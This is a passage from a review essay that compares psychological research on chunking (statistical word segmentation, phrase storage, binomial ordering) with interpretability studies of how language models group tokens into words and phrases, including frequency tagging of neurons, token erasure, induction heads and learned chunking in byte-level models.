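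Aslin and Saffran describe how nesting could arise from the same kind of learning. Once infants have learned some words, the words become elements with statistics of their own, and they can group these in turn. An adult listener should then have units of several sizes active at once.

Nai Ding and colleagues looked for these units in 2016 by presenting units of each size at a different rate, a design described in Frank and Yang's *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (2018). Listeners heard a syllable every 250 milliseconds, or four per second (4 Hz). In the main condition, every two syllables made a word or phrase (2 Hz) and every four made a sentence (1 Hz), as in "dry fur rubs skin". The researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields and measured how strongly the signal rose and fell at each rate.

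| What people heard | Rates with a peak |
|---|---|
| English sentences of two two-word phrases (played slightly slower) | 4, 2 and 1 Hz |
| Chinese sentences with a two-syllable noun and a two-syllable verb or verb phrase | 4, 2 and 1 Hz |
| Only the Chinese verbs and verb phrases | 4 and 2 Hz |
| Chinese sentences with a one-syllable verb and a three-syllable noun or noun phrase | 4 and 1 Hz |
| Shuffled Chinese syllables | 4 Hz |

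The peaks appear at the frequencies expected from the sizes of the linguistic units. The two slower peaks also depend on knowing the language. According to *Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses*, English speakers who heard Mandarin sentences had the 4 Hz peak, while the slower peaks appeared when people heard their native language.

Frank and Yang then reproduced almost the whole pattern with a model that doesn't represent phrases or sentences. They replaced each word with a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text, in which words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. "Fur" has the same numbers wherever it appears, and the model never combines words. The sequence of numbers still had peaks at the phrase and sentence rates, because in the English material every second word is a noun and every fourth is a verb. Numbers that recorded only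 each word's most common part of speech gave similar results.

The peaks may come from categories that recur at regular intervals rather than from chunks. Frank and Yang don't claim to have ruled out chunks. They propose a test that keeps the adjectives and verbs in place but replaces the nouns with random words of other types. The 1 Hz peak should disappear if it depends on sentences and remain if it depends on categories.

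### The same method applied to language models

An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, applied this method to six language models: GPT-2, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. A model doesn't process words in real time, so they treated each English word or Chinese syllable as if it lasted 250 milliseconds. They recorded the activation of every neuron in one part of each layer and looked for rhythms at 1 Hz and 2 Hz.

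An and colleagues found "sentence neurons" (1 Hz), "phrase neurons" (2 Hz) and neurons with both rhythms in all six models. They counted a neuron only if its rhythm differed from what 1,000 random shuffles of its activations produced, and if the difference between its responses to real and scrambled sentences was at least two standard deviations above the average. These neurons were most common in early layers of the Gemma models, middle layers of GPT-2, and late layers of the Llama models and GLM-4. The highest share in any layer was 27% in Gemma, 22% in Gemma 2, 11% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1.

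Finding some such neurons in every model isn't surprising, since a threshold set relative to the average will usually leave a few neurons above it. A more serious problem is that neurons for parts of speech could pass as all three types. Suppose a neuron's activation repeats the values a, b, c, d over the four words of each sentence. Up to a constant, the strengths of its rhythms are

1 Hz: √((a − c)² + (b − d)²)

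2 Hz: |a − b + c − d|

The English sentences mostly run adjective, noun, verb, noun. Three imaginary neurons that respond only to part of speech would give these results:

| Neuron | Activations | 1 Hz | 2 Hz | Would count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nouns | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | Phrase neuron |
| Responds to verbs | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| High for adjectives, medium for nouns, low for verbs | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | Sentence neuron |

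None of these neurons represents a phrase or a sentence. Because An and colleagues knew of Frank and Yang's result, they compared each text with a version that scrambled the word order within sentences. But scrambling destroys both the phrases and the regular positions of the categories, so we can't tell from this comparison which one produced the rhythm. Frank and Yang's test with replaced nouns would be more informative and would take little compute to run on a model.

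An and colleagues also tested more natural sentences, with one set all eight words long and another all nine. The eight-word sentences gave peaks at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz, and the nine-word sentences at about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. They interpret several of these peaks as phrases of different lengths, and the one at 0.89 Hz as a half-sentence "breath group". But sentence length is enough to explain where the peaks fall. At four words per second, a pattern that repeats every nine words can have peaks only at multiples of 4/9 Hz, or about 0.44 Hz.

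An and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 26 Chinese speakers. Phrase responses became less common and sentence responses more common from the auditory cortex towards frontal language areas. In the models, layers with many phrase neurons also had many sentence neurons, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. The corresponding correlation across twelve brain regions was not significant. Twelve regions are too few to establish that phrase and sentence responses are independent, but the models show no sign of the progression from smaller to larger units that the brain recordings suggest.

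### Networks that learn where to cut

Some networks have to find boundaries by design. They read raw bytes (usually one per English letter) and group them into longer pieces, so they need no separate tokenizer.

The Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni et al., 2024) starts a new piece where the next byte is hard to predict. A small separate model assigns a probability p to each possible next byte, and the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how hard the byte is to predict. This is close to the cue infants use. In the stream of invented words, the entropy of the next syllable is 0 bits inside a word and log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, at the end of one, so any threshold between those values would recover the words.

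H-Net learns its boundaries together with everything else. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, took the term "chunking" from cognitive psychology. At each byte, the network compares a vector q for the current byte with a vector k for the previous one:

boundary score = ½ × (1 − cos(q, k))

A new piece starts wherever the score is 0.5 or more. A cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, so the piece continues, but a cosine of −0.2 gives 0.6 and starts a new one. Only the vectors at boundaries go on to the main network, which does most of the computation. Training also penalises departures from a target rate of boundaries, since the network might otherwise keep every byte or discard too many. The target that the designers choose therefore largely determines the average length of the pieces, while the network learns where to place the boundaries.

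With one level of chunking, H-Net put most of its boundaries at spaces, and it performed about as well as a version with a fixed rule to cut at spaces. At the smaller of two model sizes, both encoded test text at 0.755 bits per byte. At the larger size, the fixed rule was slightly better (0.726 against 0.728). So in English the network had mostly learned a trivial rule. But it often still cut between words after Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces, which the fixed rule could not do.

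A second level, which groups the pieces from the first, lowered the figure to 0.743 at the smaller size. In the example passage that Hwang and colleagues show, this level makes "such as" and "the backbone" each a single piece. "Such as" is a plausible chunk for a human reader. "The backbone" is a grammatical phrase, but few people would have it stored as a familiar item. Testing the boundary prediction requires knowing how often the boundaries match words or phrases, which we can't tell from an example passage.

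Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, fixed the boundaries in advance. Their network compresses each sentence into one vector, and when it processes later sentences it can access earlier ones only through these vectors, up to 40 at a time. After training on 50 million tokens, it reached a perplexity of 23.2, against 24.0 for a comparable GPT-2. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The advantage shrank when they replaced sentences with fixed-length spans of tokens. The end of a sentence is apparently a better place to compress text than an arbitrary point, at least for small networks.

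These designs show which boundaries are useful to a network that must divide its input. They are weaker evidence for the boundary prediction than boundaries found in an ordinary language model would be, because an ordinary model doesn't have to divide text further than its tokenizer does.

### Boundaries in ordinary language models

Vegeto (2026), in *Right Reset*, found a boundary signal in ordinary models by deleting text. For each possible boundary, the method removes everything before it, runs the model again on the next 24 tokens, and compares the new activations with the original ones:

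score = average of cos(original activation, activation without the earlier text)

A high score means that the model processes the continuation in much the same way without what came before, so that point is a good candidate for a boundary. The idea resembles transitional probability on a larger scale, since a low transitional probability also means that what comes before does little to predict what comes next.

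Vegeto joined short records on similar topics into continuous text, deleted the separators, and tried to recover the original records. The method recovered 47.7% of them cleanly with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model. Using a standard embedding model to compare the meaning of the text on either side of a possible boundary recovered 25.9%, and the best measure that used the same Qwen layer without deleting anything recovered 19.0%. The signal was strongest about three-quarters of the way through the model's layers, so it isn't just a property of the input tokens. On Wikipedia articles, where topics change more visibly between sections, the method did no better than the embedding model.

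This is good evidence that ordinary models carry information about boundaries, but these boundaries were between separate documents, which are much larger than human chunks, and no people marked boundaries in the text.

Other researchers have directly compared where models and people place the boundaries between events in a story. Michelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3 to divide stories into events, and its boundaries were closer to the human consensus than the average person's were. This result is based on the model's written answers, which may differ from how its activations are organised. In Vegeto's experiment, an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size recovered only 3.1% of the records when asked to score the boundaries.

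Kumar and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2's predictions instead of its answers. People listened to three stories and marked the event boundaries. These boundaries were associated with words that sharply changed GPT-2's predictions about what would come next, rather than with words it found improbable. Supporting the boundary prediction requires this kind of result, which separates people's boundaries from the simplest statistic, word probability. The result still concerns the model's output, and a fuller test would look for the same boundaries in its activations.

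### What an explicitly nested memory looks like

None of these experiments shows that a large unit in a network depends on smaller ones. That dependence is explicit in TRELLIS, the grammar-learning program from the first section. Singaravadivelan and Langley describe how it parses, for example, "the cat saw a dog". For each of the four pairs of neighbouring words, the program checks whether it has processed similar pairs often enough and in similar surroundings. It replaces the best pair, perhaps "a dog", with a single element and repeats the process on the shorter sequence. It stops when one element remains or no pair passes this check.

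The stored record of a phrase refers to the categories of its parts, not the words themselves. For example, the record for "saw a dog" refers to the category that contains "a dog".

Singaravadivelan and Langley tested TRELLIS on artificial grammars with three, six and eight types of phrase, training it on 320 sentences at a time. Errors in parsing new sentences and in generating grammatical ones both fell to about 20% almost immediately, and then to low percentages. But every training sentence was already correctly divided into phrases, though without labels such as "noun phrase", so unlike infants, TRELLIS never had to find the boundaries itself.

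TRELLIS should still pass the first section's test for nesting, because removing the category that contains "a dog" would impair its recognition of "saw a dog". Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model using the neurons that An and colleagues identified. They would silence the phrase neurons, check whether the sentence neurons lose their 1 Hz rhythm, and compare the result with silencing an equal number of other neurons in the same layers.

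## Words and names split across several tokens

Llama-2-7b, a language model Meta released in 2023, receives the word "northeastern" as four tokens: *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. The tokenizer splits text based on frequency, and none of these pieces means "north" or "east". The splits can be arbitrary. For example, "Hawaii" is two tokens when capitalized and four when not.

"Northeastern" is a stronger test of grouping than "cheesecake", whose parts already carry most of its meaning. The tokens in "northeastern" don't mean a direction on their own, so if the model treats the word as a direction, that meaning must come from combining them. Researchers call turning such tokens back into words *detokenization*.

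*Attention* brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and each layer divides this job among many *attention heads* (32 per layer in Llama-2-7b). A *feed-forward block* then transforms the activation at each position separately, so it can combine the pieces of a word or name only after attention has brought information about them to the same position.

### Token erasure

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, asked what information a model's activations contain at the last token of a word or name. For example, the activation at "Wars" in "Star Wars" might contain some record of "Star". They trained linear probes to predict the current token, the three before it and the next one, with a separate probe for each layer and relative position. They then tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts about named subjects,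 all of which Llama-2-7b had completed correctly.

In ordinary text, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell gradually over the layers. At the last token of a name that spans several tokens, it collapsed in the early layers, even for the current token. The same thing happened at the ends of about 80,000 split words from Wikipedia. Feucht and colleagues call this *token erasure*, and they think it is a sign of a process that turns the pieces into a single item. Accuracy fell much less at the first and middle tokens of a name. When the name was a single token, the probes correctly identified the token before it nearly every time. The effect therefore seems to depend on completing an item of several tokens.

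A failed linear probe shows only that the information is no longer in a form the probe can read, so "erasure" overstates the evidence. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) found spelling information in last-token activations by reading them through the attention heads that copy literal text. After this transformation, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" was closest to "dancing". Many of their test words are probably single tokens, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does show that one activation can hold both a word's form and its meaning.

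### The erasure score

If erasure marks the end of a unit, a program could search for units by looking for erasure. For a sequence of n tokens, from position p to position q, Feucht and colleagues defined the score

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + the sum of w(t, i) × δ(t, i) over t from p to q and i = −1, −2] / (1 + 2n)

where δ(t, i) is the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. The weight w is +1 if that token belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. Forgetting what is inside raises the score, and forgetting what is outside lowers it.

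The score for "Northeastern" has nine terms, six for tokens inside the word and three for tokens before it. If each probability fell by 0.5 for the tokens inside the word and by 0.1 for the tokens before it, the score would be (3.0 − 0.3)/9 = 0.3.

A high score doesn't measure erasure alone, because the score also rises when the probes get better at identifying the tokens before the sequence. In a two-token word, only two of the formula's five terms concern tokens inside the word, so erasure can contribute at most 0.4. "Storm", split into two tokens, scored 0.716, the second-highest score on one of the published lists, so at least 0.316 of its score must have come from tokens outside the word.

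Feucht and colleagues read out a model's vocabulary by cutting each document into non-overlapping sequences, choosing the highest-scoring first, and keeping those that occurred more than once. Five hundred Wikipedia articles yielded about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 900 for Llama-3-8b.

| | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered sequences that were split words or named entities | 44.9% | about 5% |
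| Split words in the articles that the method found | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Plausible units | "Mediterranean", "North Dakota" | "Royal Navy", "gold medalists" |
| Doubtful units | "enn State", "0 Women" | "an unincorpor", "its population was" |

The 44.9% is encouraging, though hard to judge without knowing how many words a random segmentation would produce. The result for Llama-3-8b is poor. Feucht and colleagues point out that its tokenizer has four times as many entries, so its implicit units may be longer expressions. That could explain some of the list, but not the low recall, which counts only words that Llama-3-8b's own tokenizer splits. The probes showed erasure at the ends of such words in Llama-3-8b, so the problem is probably the score. Requiring a sequence to occur more than once must also have excluded many words.

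### Rebuilding a broken word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents a whole word when it receives the word in pieces. They took words that Llama-2-7b normally receives as one token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces (*ca*, *ts*). At each layer, they checked which entry in the model's vocabulary best matched the activation at the last piece. Around layer 15, the best match was the original word more than 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words were matched in at least one layer. Typos such as "develfopment" also break a word into unfamiliar pieces, but the best match was still the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the most successful layer.

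The tokenizer's vocabulary has no entry for "Northeastern", so the word is split into several tokens. For words like this, Kaplan and colleagues took the activation at the last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word 64% of the time, although it had never received such an activation as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation produced the right word. They conclude that the model has an *inner lexicon* that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but incomplete.

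A model's ability to repeat a word is weaker evidence than it seems that an activation represents the word as one unit, because the model could also repeat "northeastern" from an activation that stored *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern* as a list. Erasure is evidence against a list, since the probes can hardly find the separate tokens by layer 9. But neither group tested both repetition and erasure on the same words.

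Kaplan and colleagues also in effect tested the familiarity prediction. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words while keeping each token in a typical place, so that *ing* stayed at the end. A simple classifier could tell words from nonwords with 89% accuracy from the last token's activation at layer 13, but only 61% from the second-to-last token's. They argue that the model recognises whole words and not just common token sequences, since the early tokens of a word occur together at least as often as the whole word does. The comparison between the two tokens isn't quite fair, because at the second-to-last token the model has processed less of the word. But the classifier also mistook the rare word "Unitarianism" for a nonword and the nonword "nonwith" for a word, as one would expect if the model is sensitive to how often a sequence occurred in training.

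### How the pieces combine

To test whether the model uses the rebuilt word, Kaplan and colleagues looked for feed-forward outputs that resembled the full word and removed them, which affected only about 5% of layers. For split words such as *eat* + *ing*, the recovery rate dropped from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs made almost no difference. They also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split. It was right 88% of the time normally, 74% after random removals, and 41% after they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name. This is good evidence that the model relies on the rebuilt word.

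Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the work of attention from that of the feed-forward blocks by comparing split words that share one piece. Llama-2-7b builds an activation from *po* + *or* that is close to the one it has for "poor", but it fails to build "error" from *err* + *or*. Both words end in the same token, so the difference must come through attention. Copying the attention output in the second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53% of the gap between failing and succeeding at "poor". When the pairs shared their first piece, as in *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%.

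They also tried the attention patch on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. This comes close to the comparison chunking research calls for, between a unit and a loose sequence. But the two sets aren't well matched, which could account for part of the difference. Swapping *po* for *err* changes the whole word, while swapping "the" for "a" barely changes what "cat" means.

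The two groups disagree about whether the model looks the word up or computes it. Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward blocks store words and retrieve them. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of one such block by amounts from 0 to 4, found that the match with the intact word changed smoothly, and concluded that the block isn't doing a discrete lookup. This argument is weak, because adding a growing multiple of a vector would change the match smoothly even if the block had retrieved that vector from storage. A more informative test would vary the block's input gradually and check whether its output jumps from one word to another.

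Busigin and Pinter's most surprising examples are words that the model recognises only when they are split in certain places. It recognises *ad* + *vanced*, but after *advance* + *d* it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the *d* had started "draft" or "diet". It also recognises *sh* + *own* but not *show* + *n*. Busigin and Pinter picked some of these examples for their large contrast, so they may not be typical. Still, a human reader would find *show* + *n* the more natural division, and nothing in chunking research suggests that a familiar part should make the whole word harder to recognise. The split probably matters because the model combines the pieces when it reaches the last one, and a lone *n* gives little indication of which word it finishes.

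### Newer and larger models

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models. The number of layers the steps took depended on how a model encodes token order, not on its size. But none of the models has much more than 7 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied the repetition test to Qwen3-30B, a larger and more recent model, and looked for parts of words as well as whole words. The tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into *L*, *ay* and *la*. After the first layer, the model could repeat "Lay" from the activation at *ay*, and by the fifth layer it could repeat the full name from the activation at *la*. The same progression appeared in several languages.

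This looks like nesting, and Busigin and Pinter have some causal evidence on whether it is. In five-token words, they replaced the activations at all the middle tokens with those from a word the model had failed to rebuild. The match at the last token fell by up to 21%. The middle tokens therefore contribute, but they may only be passing along information from the first token. To test nesting properly, someone would have to disable the representation of "Lay" and see whether the representation of "Layla" gets worse.

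Mehta and colleagues also compared four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, on four languages that tokenizers split poorly. The larger models generally rebuilt more, measured by how many tokens the rebuilt words and parts could save, but the 4-billion-parameter model was an exception. All of these models are probably much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

An extreme version of the split-word test feeds a model single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with four sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position.

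| Model | Words recovered at the best layer | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 |

Yang and colleagues then subtracted each word's direction from the activations at its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late, so the models use the recovered words early on. Blocking attention between a word's characters in early layers reduced both recovery and accuracy. But recovery alone can't explain the accuracy, because Qwen2.5-7B recovered fewer words than Llama-3.2-3B and lost far less accuracy. Timing may partly explain this, since Llama-3.2-3B recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers.

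### Copying tokens and copying words

If the rebuilt word is a chunk, later parts of the network should handle it as a whole. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* by looking at how language models copy text. Researchers already knew of *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated text by finding its earlier occurrence and copying the token that came next.

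Their prompts contained some random tokens and then a name or a word, for example "waxwing" (*w*, *ax*, *wing*). The random tokens then appeared again, followed by *w*. In a second run they replaced the first half of the prompt, so that there was nothing to copy. They patched the output of one head from the first run into the second, at the position just before the final *w*. A head that copies single tokens should make *w* more likely there. A head that copies the whole word should also make *ax* more likely one step later:

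word-copying score = average of [P(second token, with the patch) − P(second token, without it)]

To find the heads that copy single tokens, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token.

Few heads ranked high on both scores, and the two groups attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into *window*, *p* and *ane*, the token-copying heads attend to *window* and the word-copying heads attend to *ane*. Feucht and colleagues call the two groups *token induction heads* and *concept induction heads*. They use "concept" for the meaning of a word or name, not for a category such as "verb".

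Single heads have tiny effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next strongest. Feucht and colleagues report that no head raised the probability of the second of two random tokens by even a third as much as the best concept heads did for the second token of a name, which suggests that concept heads don't simply copy lists. But comparing probabilities is misleading here, because the same increase in a token's logit adds more probability to a plausible continuation than to a random one.

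Removing many heads together gave clearer results. The model saw a list of ten words and had to copy or translate it, or supply synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b the results were:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

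When 32 token heads were removed from Llama-2-7b, which has 1,024 heads in total, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. It left out "not without pleasure" and moved another phrase, but kept most of the meaning. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Concept heads also work across languages. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while the model translated the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, then patched them in while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

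These experiments separate meaning from form more clearly than wholes from parts. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, when every word was a single token, so concept heads don't only handle groups of tokens. The result that bears most directly on chunks is that these heads retrieve a whole word, such as "windowpane", by attending to one position.

The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense tokens, and in Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Pythia's heads may have failed to separate because the model trained on far less text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a survey of attention heads that fits the two-route account, but it observed the heads without removing them.

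### The comparison with human reading

The name "dual-route" comes from the psychology of reading, where it refers to the theory that people can either turn letters into sounds piece by piece or go directly from the written word to its meaning. In *deep dyslexia*, the letter-to-sound route is damaged but the route to meaning is still usable. In 1966, John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who, after a brain injury, read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school".

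Feucht and colleagues tested only the part of this parallel that concerns networks, and the rest is illustration. They found that damaging one set of heads can destroy verbatim copying but spare meaning, and that damaging another set does roughly the reverse. They treat tokens as the equivalent of letters, but a network that copies text never has to produce sounds. They didn't compare the model's errors with patients' errors, and the examples look rather different. The patient replaced a word with a related one, while Llama-2-7b mostly rearranged a sentence and left parts out.

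The theory suggested a useful experiment, but it is about access to words, so its success here is not evidence for the psychology of chunking.

### Frequency, unity and the last token

All of these studies find the unit at the last token, because the model reads from left to right and the activation at a position can't depend on later tokens. "Space" might be the start of "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model can't identify the Seattle landmark until it has read further. It doesn't always need the last piece, though. After "The", *E* and *iff*, a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower. Chunking research did not predict this location, and might have suggested the opposite, since newborns remember the first syllable of a word. A model like BERT, which reads in both directions, would not have the same reason to favour the last piece.

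The location also shows a difference from Miller's recoding, in which one item replaces several. Llama-2-7b adds a unit for "northeastern" but keeps the word's four token positions, and only the last of them shows strong erasure.

The evidence for the frequency prediction is suggestive but limited. The model seems not to recognise some rare words, and Mehta and colleagues got poor results in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support. But none of these studies compared combinations whose parts are equally common, as the prediction requires. The tokenizer makes that comparison harder because it has already turned the most frequent combinations into single tokens. When Mehta and colleagues added new tokens to a model, choosing words it could already rebuild worked better than choosing frequent sequences. But they counted frequencies in small samples of text, not in the model's training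 data, so this result isn't evidence against the prediction.

The evidence for unity is stronger. When researchers remove the rebuilt word, the model gets worse at using it, and the concept heads retrieve the whole word from one position. Singhvi and colleagues found weak interactions between pieces of the same word in BERT, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with that evidence, because the surrounding text can often make up for a missing piece. The interaction test from the first section would help settle the matter, but none of the studies of split words used it.

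Even so, chunking research deserves only modest credit for this success. Before anyone looked inside these models, people knew they could answer questions about places whose names are split into meaningless tokens, so the models had to be combining the tokens somehow. Training to predict the next token would also be enough to produce this result, because knowing that the last four tokens spelled "northeastern" helps a lot in guessing the next one.

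## Frequent phrases: stored whole or built from parts

The tokens of "northeastern" mean little until a model combines them. But anyone who knows the words and grammar of "don't have to worry" can work out its meaning each time, so they don't need to store the phrase.

Linguists disagree about whether people store phrases they could build from their parts. Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman argue that people memorize exceptions, such as "went" and idioms, and use rules to produce everything regular. Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Abstract knowledge versus direct experience in processing of binomial expressions*, trace this view to a concern with economy, because one rule that adds "-ed" saves storing every regular past tense, and phrases far outnumber words. Pinker accepts that people may also memorize some extremely common regular forms. Usage-based theories, associated with Joan Bybee and Adele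 Goldberg, claim that people store any phrase they meet often enough, even if its meaning follows entirely from its words.

Regular phrases are therefore a good test of the frequency prediction, because frequency is the only obvious reason to store them.

### Reading and listening to frequent phrases

Arnon and Snider, in *More than words*, found that people process frequent four-word phrases faster than rare ones. For example, people judged "don't have to worry" to be a sensible English phrase faster than "don't have to wait", even though the words and shorter sequences in the two phrases were matched for frequency. But Morgan and Levy point out that the situations the phrases describe may not be equally familiar. Perhaps people are more used to the idea of not having to worry. Arnon and Snider had checked that both kinds of phrase seemed equally plausible, but nearly all the ratings were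 so high that the check could have missed a difference.

Even without this problem, faster reading would be weak evidence that people store frequent phrases whole. "Worry" may just be easier to predict after "don't have to", and a reader who only tracks transitional probabilities would also read it faster.

Listening experiments are more informative, because prediction and storage should have opposite effects in them. In an experiment by Sosa and MacFarlane that Kong (2018) describes, people listened for the word "of". They were slower to detect it in frequent pairs such as "sort of" than in rare ones such as "colleague of". If they were only predicting the next word, they should have been faster in the frequent pairs. But if people retrieve "sort of" as one item, they may have to take it apart to find the "of".

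In 2009, Kapatsinski and Radicke asked people to listen for "up" in phrases. People responded faster when the phrase was of medium frequency than when it was rare, but they slowed down again for the most frequent phrases. Prediction could explain the speedup, and storing the most frequent phrases whole could explain the slowdown. The slowdown could instead occur because speakers pronounce frequent phrases less clearly, which would make "up" harder to hear. Bybee and Scheibman found that "don't" is more reduced in "I don't know" than in less common phrases.

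### "Bread and butter", "bishops and seamstresses"

Researchers can avoid comparing different situations by studying *binomials*, which are pairs of words joined by "and". "Bread and butter" and "butter and bread" have the same words and the same meaning, but people strongly prefer the first. Siyanova-Chanturia, Conklin and van Heuven (2011), in *Seeing a phrase "time and again" matters*, showed that people read common binomials faster in the preferred order. They may do so because they have encountered that order more often, or because it follows general rules, such as putting shorter words first.

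Morgan and Levy separated the two explanations. They built a statistical model that predicts the order of a binomial from seven general rules. They tested 42 common binomials and 42 new ones, such as "bishops and seamstresses", that were too rare to appear in a database built from nearly 500 billion words of books. For the common ones, they counted how often each order occurs.

| Task | What predicted preferences for new binomials | What predicted preferences for common binomials |
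|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more natural order (75 people) | General rules | Both, but experience with the phrase more strongly |
| Reading one word at a time (400 people) | General rules | Experience with the phrase only |

They conclude that people build new phrases from their parts and increasingly reuse frequent ones whole. In a later experiment, reported in *Productive knowledge and item-specific knowledge trade off as a function of frequency*, Morgan and Levy (2024) found some influence of experience even for binomials that occur less than once in ten million words. A college-age speaker, who has encountered perhaps 350 million words, would have encountered such a binomial fewer than 35 times.

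This is good evidence that people remember something about particular phrases, but they might remember only that "butter" is likely after "bread and", not the whole phrase as a unit. Goodwin, Levin and Morgan (2025), in *Syntactic Choice Is Shaped by Fine-Grained, Item-Specific Knowledge*, found a similar pattern where there is no fixed phrase to store. English speakers can say "throw me the beachball" or "throw the beachball to me", and the choice depends partly on general rules and partly on the verb. The common verb "give" departs far from the general rules, while the less common "chuck" mostly follows them. Knowledge about particular items can therefore grow with frequency without being knowledge of a chunk.

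### Binomials in language models

Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested 594 binomials on eight language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3 with 70 billion. They measured each model's preference as

preference = log [P(A and B) / P(B and A)]

where each probability is the product of the model's predictions for the successive words. Suppose a model finds "bread" and "butter" equally likely as first words, and "and" equally likely after either. If it gives "butter" a probability of 0.4 after "bread and", and "bread" a probability of 0.01 after "butter and", the preference is log 40, or about 3.7. The whole preference comes from predicting one word, so this measure can't show whether the model has a unit for the phrase.

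All eight models preferred the orders that are more common in text, and this preference was stronger for frequent binomials. The general rules had no detectable effect. The models seem to depend even more on experience with particular phrases than people do, since people rely on the rules when a phrase is rare.

But a phrase that is rare for a person may not be rare for a model. A college-age speaker may have heard "alibis and excuses" once, while a language model could have read it many times. Houghton and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned the rules but not needed them for phrases they had already seen. The obvious next test would use new binomials, for which Morgan and Levy found the clearest effect of rules in people.

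Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, examined activations as well as predictions. They translated 75 binomials into eight languages and tested six open-weight models, which matched the more common order better than they matched the strength of the preference. A probe could partly recover that strength from the middle and late layers of Qwen3-4B, and adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the model's preferences. However, the probe learned a single direction for all the binomials. That direction represents a property many phrases share, having a strongly preferred order, so it doesn't show whether the model has a unit for a particular phrase such as "bread and butter".

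### Looking for "up" inside "pick up"

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) report a closer counterpart to the listening experiments in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*. They trained a probe to recognise the activation at "up" when it is an ordinary preposition, then applied it to "up" in phrases such as "pick up". They reasoned that if a model treats a frequent phrase as a whole, the "up" inside it should look less like the ordinary preposition, and the probe's score should fall.

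They trained three small models, called BabyLMs, on about 150 million tokens, less than half the number of words a college-age person has experienced. They also tested OLMo-3 7B, a model trained on far more text. For each phrase they measured its frequency and its predictability:

predictability = log (uses of the verb with "up" / uses of the verb without "up")

If a verb occurs 1,000 times and 600 of those are before "up", its predictability is log(600/400), or about 0.4. The table shows how the probe's score at the last layer changed when frequency or predictability rose by one standard deviation.

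| Model | Average score | Effect of frequency | Effect of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 7.13 | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| BabyLM 350M | 6.46 | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 8.21 | −0.74 | −0.14 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 8.25 | −1.00 | −2.72 |

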